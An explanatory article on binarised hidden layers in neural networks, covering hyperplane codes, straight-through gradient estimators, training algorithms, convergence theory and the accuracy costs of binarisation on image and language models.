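# Binary activations in the hidden layers of neural networks: effects on training and interpretability

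## What does binarising a hidden layer mean?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units called neurons, arranged in layers. The network takes in numbers describing an input, such as the pixels of an image, processes them through one or more hidden layers, and outputs a prediction. In most networks today, a hidden neuron can output any number in a continuous range. Binarising a hidden layer means allowing each of its neurons only two possible outputs, usually 0 and 1 or −1 and +1. An engineer can build the network with two-valued neurons from the start, or train an ordinary network and then reduce its hidden outputs to bits.

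Two-valued units are older than continuous ones. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled nerve cells as units that fire only when their input reaches a threshold, and showed that networks of such units can compute any logical function. Interest in two-valued units revived in the 2010s because they need little computation. Some researchers have since taken them up because a yes-or-no decision seems easier to follow than a long decimal.

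### From a weighted sum to a bit

A neuron does its work in two steps. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias; the total is its pre-activation. It then applies a fixed function, the activation function, to that total and passes the result on. For a neuron with two inputs,

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and h = φ(z),

where z is the pre-activation, φ the activation function and h the output. Training sets the weights and the bias, while φ stays the same throughout. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, write a whole deep network as these two operations in alternation, one pair per layer. One of the activation functions they study is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive pre-activation alone and replaces a negative one with 0.

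The step function outputs 1 if the pre-activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. Khalife, Cheng and Basu (2021), in *Neural networks with linear threshold activations*, also call it the Heaviside activation, unit step or McCulloch–Pitts neuron, and point out that it retains only the sign of the weighted sum. The sign function applies the same test but outputs +1 or −1. Doubling a step output and subtracting 1 gives a sign output. If the next layer's weights and biases can take any value, they can absorb this change, so the choice doesn't affect what the network can compute. Khalife and colleagues treat a pre-activation of exactly zero as "off", whereas Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, treat it as "on". This difference affects only inputs that lie exactly on a boundary.

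Binarising discards the magnitude, or absolute size, of each neuron's output. For ReLU and several smoother activation functions, *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes each neuron's output as a sign, −1 or +1, multiplied by a magnitude that is never negative (a ReLU output of 0 is given the sign −1). The sign depends only on which side of zero the pre-activation falls. Every ordinary network of this type therefore already has a bit attached to each neuron, and binarising the layer keeps only that bit. It also makes training harder, because the standard training method follows slopes and both two-valued functions are flat everywhere except at the jump.

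### The hyperplane picture

The points where a neuron's pre-activation equals zero form a straight line if the neuron has two inputs, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent, if it has more. A binary neuron's output shows which side of its hyperplane the input is on. A layer of n such neurons divides the input space with n hyperplanes and gives each input a code of n bits.

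Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three neurons with these rules:

- h₁ is on if x₁ exceeds 0.5;
- h₂ is on if x₂ exceeds 0.5;
- h₃ is on if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.2.

For the input (0.9, 0.4), the pre-activations are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU layer would output 0.4, 0 and 0.1. The binary layer outputs 1, 0 and 1, written 101, which no longer shows that the first neuron exceeded its threshold by four times as much as the third. If x₁ drops to 0.7, the sum x₁ + x₂ falls to 1.1, h₃ switches off and the code becomes 100. If x₁ drops only to 0.85, the code stays at 101. But a drop from 0.81 to 0.79, though smaller, flips h₃ because the sum crosses 1.2.

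| Code | An input that produces it | x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 |
| 100 | (0.7, 0.4) | 1.1 |
| 010 | (0.4, 0.7) | 1.1 |
| 110 | (0.55, 0.55) | 1.1 |
| 101 | (0.9, 0.4) | 1.3 |
| 011 | (0.4, 0.9) | 1.3 |
| 111 | (0.9, 0.9) | 1.8 |
| 001 | none | – |

Three bits allow eight codes, and seven of them occur. The code 001 cannot occur, because if neither input exceeds 0.5, their sum is at most 1.0 and h₃ must be off. Seven is also the most that any three lines could give. Montúfar and colleagues quote Zaslavsky's theorem that n hyperplanes in d dimensions make at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For three lines in a plane, that is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Ten neurons reading the same two inputs could produce at most 56 of the 1,024 ten-bit codes. With at least as many inputs as neurons, the formula gives the full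 2ⁿ, so this restriction disappears.

The inputs that share a first-layer code form an intersection of half-spaces. This region is convex, so if two inputs share a code, every input on the straight line between them does too. *Hyperplane Neural Codes and the Polar Complex* (Itskov, Kunin and Rosen, 2018) studies which collections of codes a one-layer network can produce. It gives a collection of eleven codes on four neurons that overlapping convex shapes in the plane can generate, but that half-spaces cannot generate in any arrangement that survives small shifts of the boundaries.

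A code can also be missing because no example in the data produces it. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, call the codes that a class of inputs produces "allowed" for that class and all others "forbidden". Their smallest example is a network for the exclusive-or function (on when exactly one of two binary inputs is on). Its two inputs and two hidden neurons together have sixteen conceivable codes. The four possible input pairs produce four of these, two for each class, and the list is complete because it covers every possible input. For images, their procedure collects codes from training examples, so a new image may produce a "forbidden" code, whereas no input can produce the code 001 above.

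### What later layers receive

The inputs (0.7, 0.4) and (1.0, 0.1) both have the code 100. The later layers receive the same three bits for both, so the network must give both the same output. Leblanc and Germain (2022) point out in *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks* that later layers can merge regions the first layer has separated, but cannot separate inputs to which it has given the same code. This limits how low the training error can go. If two training examples in one region have target values 2 and 4, the network minimises their squared error by outputting 3 for both.

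The network as a whole is piecewise constant, with a fixed output on each region of the input space and jumps at the boundaries. Khalife and colleagues prove the converse, that two hidden layers of step units can represent any piecewise constant function exactly. With two or more input variables, a single hidden layer is not always enough. They also describe a shortcut connection that carries the original input past the binary layers to the final calculation, so the output can vary within a region. Two inputs with the same binary code can then produce different outputs, so inputs with the same code are indistinguishable only if the binary layer is the only path to the output.

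A second layer can combine simple boundaries into more complex ones. If we add to the example a second-layer neuron g that is on when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ exceeds 0.5, only three of the seven codes switch it on: 100, 010 and 110. The inputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both switch g on, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), has the code 000 and switches it off. No single line in the input space could separate the first two points from the third. The neuron g applies a single hyperplane to the codes, which are corners of a cube, so the area of the input space where g is on is made up of first-layer regions.

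### Binary weights and more than two levels

So far only the outputs have been binary. Restricting the weights is a separate choice, and it limits which hyperplanes a neuron can have. If both weights of a two-input neuron must be −1 or +1, its line can run only at 45 degrees to the axes. In the example, h₃ satisfies this restriction, but h₁ and h₂ do not, because each ignores one input and so needs a weight of zero.

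Terminology varies between papers. A binary neural network (BNN), as defined in *A comprehensive review of Binary Neural Network* (Yuan and Agaian, 2021), has two-valued activations and weights in its hidden layers. A binary-activated network, such as those of Leblanc and Germain, has two-valued activations but ordinary weights. An earlier method, BinaryConnect, used binary weights and continuous activations. *A Sugeno Integral View of Binarized Neural Network Inference* (Baaj and Prade, 2026) makes its own distinction between "binarized" networks, which compute with −1 and +1, and "binary" networks, whose neurons take inputs of 0 and 1 and apply a step function. Some designs mix the two conventions; Yuan and Agaian describe one with activations of 0 and 1 and weights of −1 and +1.

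Binarisation is the extreme case of quantisation, the practice of storing numbers with few bits. In *Quantized Neural Networks*, Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues (2016) train networks at several levels of precision, including one with 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations. Two bits give an activation four possible levels. Geometrically, a 2-bit neuron has up to three parallel hyperplanes instead of the single hyperplane of a binary neuron, so it keeps some information about distance from the boundary.

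### Memory and speed

Researchers first built BNNs to save memory and computation, not to make networks easier to understand. Conventional networks commonly store each number in 32 bits, so using one bit per number cuts memory by a factor of 32. The arithmetic also becomes simpler if both weights and activations are binary. The product of two numbers that are each −1 or +1 is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. A processor can therefore replace multiplication by storing each number as a bit, comparing whole rows of bits with an operation called XNOR (which gives 1 wherever two bits agree) and counting the ones. With n inputs and m agreements, the weighted sum is 2m − n. In an example from Baaj and Prade, the weights are (+1, +1, −1, +1) and the inputs are (+1, −1, +1, −1). Only the first position agrees, so the sum is 2 − 4 = −2.

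The speedup depends heavily on the comparison. Yuan and Agaian put the theoretical figure at 58 times. Courbariaux and colleagues measured a sevenfold speedup for a whole network that classifies handwritten digits, against a baseline they describe as unoptimised. On one large matrix multiplication, their binary code was 23 times faster than that baseline but only 3.4 times faster than cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library. The savings also apply mainly to running a trained network, because their training method still keeps a full-precision copy of every weight.

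### Three meanings of "easier to read"

The structure that makes these networks efficient also appeals to people who study how networks make decisions, because a two-valued layer has finitely many states and each bit has a definite condition for being on. Baaj and Prade note that earlier work connecting BNNs with formal reasoning mostly concerned verification, which means proving that a network will or will not behave in a certain way. Leblanc and Germain argue that binary activations suit interpretation better than ReLU because they act as thresholds, like the splits in a decision tree. Some researchers are also interested in ordinary networks whose neurons drift towards two values during training, a tendency known as polarisation.

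Claims that binary layers are "easier to read" can mean quite different things, however, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

One meaning is that the bits carry the information the task needs. In the three-neuron example, the code is enough if the correct answer depends only on whether g is on. It is not enough if the answer depends on whether x₁ exceeds 0.6, because the inputs (0.55, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.4) both have the code 100. Researchers can test this without understanding any individual bit. Göring and colleagues discard the magnitudes in a network's last hidden layer, then classify each new input by the labels of the training examples whose codes differ from its own in the fewest positions. If this works as well as the full network, the bits carry the necessary information.

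Binarising a hidden layer also means that the network's decision can be stated exactly. The neuron g is on when h₃ is off and at least one of h₁ and h₂ is on. Substituting the definitions shows that g is on exactly when at least one input exceeds 0.5 and the sum of the inputs does not exceed 1.2. Baaj and Prade show that each hidden neuron of a BNN is equivalent to a set of if-then rules. Their four-input neuron with a threshold of zero is on whenever at least two inputs match their weights, which gives six rules, one for each pair of inputs. A neuron with twenty inputs that is on when at least ten match has 184,756 such rules. The list can be shortened to "at least ten of these twenty match", but a reader then has to know what the twenty inputs are.

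The most demanding meaning is that a person can understand the statement. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are suitably scaled doses of two drugs. The rule for g then means that at least one drug is at an effective dose and the combined dose is within a safety limit, and a pharmacist could check whether that makes sense. If x₁ and x₂ are instead two of the 512 outputs of an earlier layer, the rule is just as exact, but the pharmacist would learn nothing from it. Leblanc and Germain use this standard, judging a model by whether a non-expert can follow its decision process from the model alone, so they try to limit the number of input features, neurons, layers and non-zero weights.

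Small size does not guarantee understanding either, since a single neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron might be on for pictures of bridges and for pictures of spoons. Even if its condition for being on is exact and its bit is needed to classify the pictures correctly, we can't tell from the binarised output alone whether a bridge or a spoon turned it on.

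## How can a network learn when its hidden units have no useful gradient?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. The standard method, backpropagation, calculates a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if the weight increased slightly. The training program then moves each weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and a setting called the learning rate controls that distance. Backpropagation finds each gradient using the chain rule, by multiplying the slopes of all the operations between the weight and the loss.

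One of those operations is the activation function, and for a binary neuron its slope is zero almost everywhere. Take a neuron with a single input x = 2, a weight w = 0.15 and no bias. Its pre-activation is z = 0.3, so the sign function outputs h = +1. Suppose backpropagation through the later layers gives a gradient of 0.8 for this output, so that a slightly lower output would reduce the loss. The gradient for the weight is

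∂C/∂w = (∂C/∂h) × (slope of sign at z) × x = 0.8 × 0 × 2 = 0,

where C is the loss. This zero is correct. If the weight falls from 0.15 to 0.14, the pre-activation falls to 0.28, the output is still +1 and the loss stays the same. The output changes only when the weight crosses zero, and at that point the sign function has no finite slope.

The zero also affects earlier layers, because it is a factor in the gradient of every weight that influences the loss through this neuron. If all the hidden neurons are binary, only the weights after the last hidden layer receive a useful gradient. Courbariaux and colleagues note that the exact gradient remains zero even when each bit is drawn at random.

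### The straight-through estimator

The usual solution is the straight-through estimator (STE), which keeps the hard step when calculating the network's output but replaces its zero slope with a nonzero one during backpropagation. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's single-layer learning method of the 1950s, and credits Geoffrey Hinton with extending it to networks with several binary layers in 2012. The simplest version, the identity STE, uses a slope of 1 everywhere, as if the neuron's output were equal to its pre-activation.

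Courbariaux and colleagues used a clipped version:

g_z = g_h if |z| ≤ 1, and g_z = 0 otherwise.

Here g_h is the gradient for the neuron's output and g_z is the gradient the rule assigns to its pre-activation. The rule uses the slope of hard tanh, a function that equals z between −1 and +1 and is flat outside that range.

In the example, z = 0.3 lies inside the range, so g_z = 0.8. Multiplying by the input gives a gradient of 1.6 for the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight decreases by 0.16, from 0.15 to −0.01. The pre-activation becomes −0.02, and the neuron's output flips to −1. If the weight had been 0.85, the pre-activation would have been 1.7, which is outside the range. The clipped rule would then have set the gradient to zero and left the weight at 0.85, even though the output's gradient of 0.8 indicated that a lower output would reduce the loss. Courbariaux and colleagues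 found that performance became significantly worse when the gradient was not cancelled outside the range.

The gradient of 0.8 describes the effect of small changes around an output of +1, but the flip changes the output by 2, so whether it helps depends on the loss function. If the loss is 0.2(h + 1)², the gradient at +1 is 0.8 and the flip lowers the loss from 0.8 to 0. If the loss is ½(h − 0.2)², the gradient at +1 is also 0.8, but the flip raises the loss from 0.32 to 0.72. The gradient then becomes −1.2, the next update raises the weight to 0.23, and the neuron switches back. It will keep flipping at this learning rate because the gradient isn't zero at either of its two possible outputs. Yin and colleagues call the STE's substitute a "coarse gradient" and note that it is generally not the gradient of any function.

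We can derive the clipped rule less arbitrarily by adding random noise, spread evenly between −1 and +1, to the pre-activation before taking its sign. For |z| ≤ 1, the neuron then outputs +1 with probability (z + 1)/2. At z = 0.3 this is 65%, so the average output is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. The average output equals z inside this range and stays at −1 or +1 outside it. This is hard tanh again, and its slope is the slope the clipped rule uses. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) generalizes this argument. A made-up slope can approximate the true gradient of a noisy network, and the noise distribution determines the slope's shape.

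The STE is still an approximation because it estimates the effect of a jump by extending a straight line. For one noisy neuron with output h, the true gradient of the average loss depends on the loss at +1 minus the loss at −1. The STE replaces this difference with twice the slope at the current output. If the loss is ½(h − 0.2)², the difference is 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.4, but the STE's estimate at +1 is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which has the wrong sign. The two agree if the loss is linear in the output.

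### The 2016 training algorithm

Courbariaux and colleagues binarised the weights as well as the activations, so a stored weight of 0.15 would enter their forward calculation as +1. Their program repeats the following steps for each minibatch, a small group of training examples that it processes together:

1. **Binarise the weights.** Take the sign of every stored real-valued weight, and keep the original.
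2. **Run the network forward.** In each layer, compute weighted sums from the previous layer's bits and the binary weights, rescale the sums by batch normalisation, and take their signs. The first layer reads the original, non-binary input, and the output layer skips the final sign.
3. **Run backpropagation.** At each hidden layer, set the gradient to zero wherever the normalised pre-activation is outside the range from −1 to +1. Use the binary weights to carry the remaining gradient to the layer below, and that layer's bits to calculate a gradient for each weight.
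4. **Update the stored weights.** Apply these gradients to the real-valued weights, then clip any weight that has moved beyond −1 or +1.

The stored weights allow small changes to accumulate. Each minibatch gives a noisy gradient, and training relies on averaging many of them. If a stored weight is 0.4 and each update lowers it by 0.01, the binary weight stays at +1 for about forty updates and then changes to −1. If the program kept only the signs, an update of 0.01 would turn +1 into 0.99 and the next binarisation would turn it back into +1, so the weight would never change.

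Step 4 applies the binary weight's gradient directly to the stored weight, which amounts to a second STE, for the sign function that binarises the weights. *AdaSTE* (Le, Høier and colleagues, 2021) relates this to mirror descent, an established optimisation method in which the update also skips the derivative of the function that converts stored parameters into usable ones. Its own method adapts the slope to the direction of the incoming gradient. If a stored weight is far below zero, the method increases the slope when the gradient would raise the weight, so that it can return, and keeps the slope small when the gradient would lower it further. The method was designed for networks with binary weights, so it doesn't settle how to treat binary neurons.

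Clipping limits how many updates it takes to change a stored weight's sign. Weights of 50 and 0.5 have the same sign and so the same effect on the output, but at 0.01 per update, the larger one would take about 5,000 updates to flip. If weights are clipped to between −1 and 1, none takes more than about 100.

Batch normalisation subtracts the average of a neuron's weighted sums over the minibatch, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Courbariaux and colleagues used it to speed up training and to reduce the influence of the weights' scale. It also keeps the clipped STE usable, as a rough calculation shows. A neuron with 4,096 binary inputs and binary weights adds up 4,096 terms of −1 or +1. If those terms were random, their sum would have a standard deviation of 64 and would fall between −1 and +1 only about 1% of the time, so the clipped STE would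 block almost every gradient. Ignoring the learned scale and shift, dividing by the standard deviation raises that share to about 68%.

The group tested the algorithm on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed digits (SVHN), and photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). In one of their two implementations, the MNIST network had three hidden layers of 4,096 binary neurons each and trained for 1,000 passes over the data. The table gives the share of test images that each kind of network misclassified.

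| Dataset | Binary weights and activations (two implementations) | Binary weights only | No binarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.96%, 1.40% | 1.29% | 0.94% |
| SVHN | 2.53%, 2.80% | 2.30% | 1.69% to 2.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.15%, 11.40% | 9.90% | 7.62% to 11.68% |

These results mattered in 2016 because many researchers had expected such low precision to ruin a network's performance. They are now mainly of historical interest. The images are tiny, and the last column includes networks with other designs, so the differences do not isolate the effect of binarisation. Even on these datasets, the gap was sometimes large. On CIFAR-10, the best unbinarised network made a quarter fewer errors than the better binary one. The binary networks also took longer to train.

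*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments that still use the clipped STE, with the same range, to train networks with binary hidden layers and batch normalisation between the layers.

### Why a made-up gradient can lower the loss

The examples above show that an STE update can raise the loss as well as lower it, so it is surprising that the method works so often. Yin and colleagues studied a case simple enough to analyze mathematically. Their network divides each input into m patches, applies the same weight vector w to every patch, passes each result through a step function, and combines the output bits using a second set of weights, v. A "teacher" network of the same form, with fixed weights w* and v*, provides the correct answers. The inputs are random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the analysis assumes an unlimited supply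 of them.

With unlimited data, the average loss is no longer flat. For a single patch with both output weights equal to 1, the network and the teacher disagree only on inputs that lie between their two hyperplanes. If the angle between w and w* is θ radians, they disagree on a fraction θ/π of inputs. The loss is half the squared error, so its average is θ/(2π), which falls smoothly as w turns towards w*. The average loss therefore has a true gradient, although the gradient for each example is zero.

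Yin and colleagues then compared this true gradient with the average direction that the STE gives. They considered three made-up slopes:

- the identity, with a slope of 1 everywhere;
- ReLU, with a slope of 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones;
- clipped ReLU, with a slope of 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 elsewhere.

For the ReLU version, the inner product of the STE's average direction and the true gradient for w is

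sin θ · (v·v*)² / (2(2π)^(3/2) ‖w‖),

which is never negative. The two directions are therefore never more than 90 degrees apart. Yin and colleagues also bound the size of the STE's average gradient. From these two facts they prove that, provided w does not shrink towards zero, a small enough learning rate lowers the average loss at every step until training settles at a minimum or a saddle point. (A saddle point is a flat place from which the loss can still fall in some directions.) The minimum may be only a local one. The same conclusions hold for clipped ReLU.

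The identity STE also never points against the true gradient, but its average update does not shrink to zero near certain local minima, where w points in exactly the opposite direction to w*. Training may approach such a minimum, but the updates then push it away and the loss starts to rise. These minima are poor solutions, and the average update is zero at the correct solution. The proof therefore does not establish whether the identity STE would push training away from a good solution.

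Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the choice of straight-through estimator (STE) affects how well a network trains. Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, with ordinary weights and 4-bit activations. It reached 54.16% accuracy with the identity STE, 86.59% with ReLU and 91.24% with clipped ReLU. They then took the weights trained with ReLU and clipped ReLU and continued training with the identity STE at a learning rate of 0.00001. The loss and error rate both rose significantly within 20 passes over the data. After another 200 passes at the normal learning rates, the network was still much worse than before the switch. With 2-bit activations, training with the ReLU STE also became unstable and reached only 48.05% accuracy, against 88.39% for clipped ReLU. On LeNet-5, a much shallower network trained on MNIST, the three STEs were less than one percentage point apart.

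The proof covers only a network with one hidden layer and a single shared weight vector, with Gaussian inputs, unlimited data, and answers that a network of the same form can reproduce perfectly. In a deep binary network, by contrast, most hidden layers read bits from other hidden layers, and the gradient calculation uses the made-up slope once per layer. The proof also leaves out the 2016 rule, which isn't one of the three slopes because it passes gradients on both sides of zero. The CIFAR-10 experiments do use deep networks, but with 4 or 16 activation levels instead of two. I read the result as an explanation of how an STE can work, with fairly strong evidence that the choice of slope matters more in deeper networks.

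### From unlimited to limited data

Recent theory has mostly dropped the assumption of unlimited data but still studies two-layer networks. *Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) analyses a network with binary weights and activations in the first layer and a fixed, known second layer. As before, the target outputs come from a teacher with binary weights, and the inputs are Gaussian. If each patch contains n numbers, a sample size proportional to n² is enough for the average of the weights over training to converge to the teacher's weights. The guarantee for the weights at each step, without averaging, requires a sample size proportional to n⁴.

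Jeong and colleagues prove that when the training answers contain random errors, the binary weights repeatedly reach the teacher's weights exactly, leave them, and come back. An exact match is possible because there are only finitely many weight settings, whereas in ordinary linear regression noisy data normally prevents one. Because the weights don't stay at the teacher's values, those from the last training step may be worse than some earlier ones.

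In their experiments, the guarantee also did not hold for inputs that were not Gaussian, and normalising the data improved the results. This fits with the 2016 algorithm, which relies on batch normalisation, although it normalises the weighted sums at every layer of a much larger network.

Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, studies how well an STE-trained network performs on new data, without assuming Gaussian inputs or a teacher. The network has binary activations, real-valued first-layer weights and fixed output weights, and it learns to separate two classes using the identity STE. Ying shows that if all the first-layer weights start at zero, every hidden neuron's weight vector remains a positive or negative multiple of one shared vector u. If the network also has enough neurons of each sign, training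 it is exactly equivalent to ordinary gradient-based training of u on a convex loss, where training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The STE therefore follows a true gradient of this simpler problem, even though the original network has none for it to follow.

This equivalence lets Ying measure how much the result would change if one training example were different, and use that to bound the error on new data. Suppose the classes are separated by a margin γ and no input is longer than R. After one pass through n examples, a set of weights picked at random from those the training passed through has an expected error of at most R²/(γ²n). If R = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 1%.

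The network can draw only one boundary, because all the weight vectors are multiples of u and so all the hidden neurons share a single hyperplane. Apart from inputs exactly on that hyperplane, only two binary codes occur. The network is therefore a linear classifier, however many neurons it has, and could not learn the second-layer neuron g from the earlier example. Ying does not claim this reduction to a linear classifier as new, but contributes the guarantee built on it. The equivalence would not hold with random starting weights, which most practical networks use.

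### Closeness to the step and stable gradients

Other researchers have tried to improve the made-up slope itself. A natural idea is to use a function that resembles the step more closely, steep near zero and shallow further away, or to begin with a smooth function and sharpen it gradually during training. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Estimator Meets Equilibrium Perspective*, argue that many earlier designs pursued this resemblance without counting its cost. Their alternative, ReSTE, keeps the hard sign going forward and, going backward, uses the slope of

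f(z) = sign(z) · |z|^(1/o), which is f′(z) = (1/o) · |z|^((1−o)/o).

The setting o is at least 1. The rule is the identity STE at o = 1, and the function approaches the sign function as o increases.

With o = 2, f takes the square root of z's magnitude and keeps z's sign. For the neuron with z = 0.3, it gives 0.55, which is closer to the actual output of 1 than the identity's 0.3. Its slope is 0.5 at z = 1, about 0.91 at z = 0.3 and 5 at z = 0.01. The first update, with the same incoming gradient of 0.8, moves the weight from 0.15 to about 0.004, so the neuron stays on. The pre-activation is now 0.008, where the slope is about 5.6. If the incoming gradient is still 0.8, the second update moves the weight by 0.9, to about −0.90, and the pre-activation falls to about −1.8. The identity STE would have moved the weight by 0.16 both times.

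Wu and colleagues limit these jumps by replacing the slope very close to zero with its average over a small interval, and by setting the slope far from zero to 0, as the clipped rule does. If the interval extends to 0.1 and o = 2, no slope can exceed about 3.2. They measure how closely f matches the sign function by the distance between their outputs, and stability by the variance of the gradients' absolute sizes across all the network's parameters in one update. Raising o reduces the distance but increases the variance, so they look for an intermediate value of o.

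On CIFAR-10, the VGG-small network with binary weights and activations reached 92.55% accuracy with ReSTE. Wu and colleagues list 89.90% for the 2016 method on the same network and 93.33% without binarisation. Binarisation with ReSTE lowered accuracy more on ResNet-20, from 91.70% to 86.75%. These figures suggest that a moderately steeper slope helps, though differences in training procedure might explain part of the gain over the 2016 method. Neither of the two measures shows directly whether an update will lower the loss. For example, the sign function would score perfectly on closeness, even though using its gradient makes training impossible.

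### Starting values for deep networks

Training probabilities instead of bits also avoids the made-up slope. Each weight is then a random variable that equals −1 or +1, and training adjusts its mean, which can take any value in between. A weight with a mean of 0.6, for example, is +1 with 80% probability. A neuron adds up many random terms, so its pre-activation approximately follows a bell curve. If that curve has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, the pre-activation is positive about 62% of the time and the neuron's average output is about 0.24. This average changes smoothly with the means of the weights, so ordinary backpropagation works on a "surrogate" network made of averages.

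In *Critical initialisation in continuous approximations of binary neural networks*, Stamatescu, Fuss and colleagues (2019) asked which starting values allow a surrogate with many layers to train. They used mean-field theory, which describes a very wide random network by a few averages per layer instead of tracking each neuron. They calculated how the correlation between two inputs' pre-activations changes from one layer to the next. The same calculation gives χ, the factor by which the squared size of the gradients is multiplied at each layer. Over 50 layers, a χ of 0.9 reduces the squared size to about 0.5% of its original value, while a χ of 1.1 increases it about 117-fold. An initialisation is critical when χ equals 1, so that the gradients neither vanish nor explode.

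For binary weights and neurons, Stamatescu and colleagues found critical initialisations close to the point where the biases are zero and the means of the weights have a variance of 1. The means lie between −1 and +1 and average zero, so their variance can be 1 only if every mean is −1 or +1. Training should therefore start with the sign of almost every weight nearly certain. Standard initialisation schemes instead start the values near zero. In a binary network, this makes each weight almost equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the random variation in a neuron's sum can then obscure the differences between inputs. The result depends on the type of surrogate. One that adds random noise at each layer, instead of calculating the averages by formula, has no critical initialisation when both weights and neurons are binary.

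To test the theory, they trained surrogates of up to 70 layers on half of the MNIST training set, without batch normalisation. Deeper networks became trainable as the variance of the starting means approached 1, broadly as the theory predicted. They measured accuracy on the training images after ten passes, so the test shows whether deep networks can learn at all, but not how well the networks handle new images.

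A trained surrogate must still be converted into a binary network, and this reduced accuracy, especially in deeper networks. Averaging the outputs of 100 randomly drawn binary networks came closer to the surrogate than averaging 5. A single network with fixed bits did about as well as one random draw. Stamatescu and colleagues expected the gap between the surrogate and its binary versions to narrow as further training moved the weight means towards −1 and +1. Networks trained with the STE have no such gap because they use the hard step in every forward pass.

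## How much accuracy does binarising the activations cost?

On large image datasets, the better networks with binary weights and activations come within several percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary networks of the same design, but most of them also carry continuous values past the binary layers. How much accuracy large language models lose is less clear, because many recent "binary" methods binarise only the weights and leave each activation with 16 or more possible values.

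### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet is the standard large test, in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The oldest comparison uses AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012. *Batch Normalization-Free Fully Integer Quantized Neural Networks via Progressive Tandem Learning* (2025) reproduces baseline results in which an ordinary AlexNet scored 55.9%. *1 bit is all we need* (Cabral, Pirozelli and Driemeier, 2025) lists 41.8% for a 2016 version with binary weights and activations, and 44.2% for XNOR-Net, a method from the same year that added scaling factors. Binarisation therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 12 to 14 points.

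Later work mostly used ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that scores about 70% in its ordinary form. *How to train accurate BNNs for embedded systems?* (de Putter and Corporaal, 2022) collected results up to 2021, including a binary version that reached 63.8%, about six points lower. That version was trained to imitate the outputs of a second network and had extra connections that carried continuous values. Recent gains have been much smaller. *SURGE* (2026) improved on RBONN, an earlier binary ResNet-18 method, by 0.6 points with one-stage training and 0.2 points with two-stage training.

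Networks designed for phones are harder to binarise. MobileNet V1 relies on depth-wise convolutions, in which each filter reads only one channel of the image representation. A three-by-three filter then adds up nine terms, and if each is −1 or +1, only ten different sums are possible. In *BD-Net*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) claim the first successful binarisation of such layers, but they needed convolutions with three possible values and an additional shortcut.

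*Beyond a Single Sign* (Gupta, Yayla and Kumar, 2026) reports 59.95% accuracy on ImageNet for a binary image transformer with 22.5 million parameters. It gives no full-precision result for the same design, so this figure doesn't show how much accuracy was lost to binarisation. All these networks also have binary weights, so the accuracy gaps reflect the combined effect of binarising weights and activations.

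### Language models

Language models allow a partial separation. They are usually measured by perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token (a word or piece of a word) as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

*Achieving Binary Weight and Activation for LLMs Using Post-Training Quantization* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to compress LLaMA-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model from 2023. In the table, "1 + 1" means one bit for the weight itself and another that assigns it to one of two groups with different scales.

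| Method | Bits per weight | Bits per activation | Perplexity | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16 | 16 | 5.68 | 64.1% |
| Atom | 4 | 4 | 6.30 | 62.2% |
| Song and colleagues | 1 + 1 | 4 | 8.58 | 54.9% |
| BiLLM | 1 + 1 | 16 | 35.04 | 45.6% |
| BiLLM | 1 + 1 | 4 | 18,304 | 37.9% |

The two BiLLM rows differ only in their activations. Reducing these to 16 levels (4 bits) brought accuracy close to that of random guessing, which would average about 37.5% because three of the tests offer two answers and three offer four. Atom also uses 4-bit activations but loses less than two points. The damage therefore depends on how precise the weights are and on how the method treats outliers, the few activations that are far larger than the rest.

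*DBellQuant* (2025) explains why outliers are a problem. If 16 evenly spaced levels cover the range from −3 to 3, they are 0.4 apart, and most of the small values are rounded to just a few of them. *DBellQuant* transforms the activations to shrink their range to −0.4 to 0.4, so the levels are about 0.05 apart.

Song and colleagues kept the 128 channels with the largest activations, about 3% of the total, at 8 bits. In a version with 1-bit weights and 4-bit activations, this cut the perplexity from 216,713 to 6,749. Choosing better values for the binary weights lowered it to 127, and adding a second bit to each weight lowered it to 8.69. Most of the improvement beyond that from the 8-bit channels therefore came from the weights.

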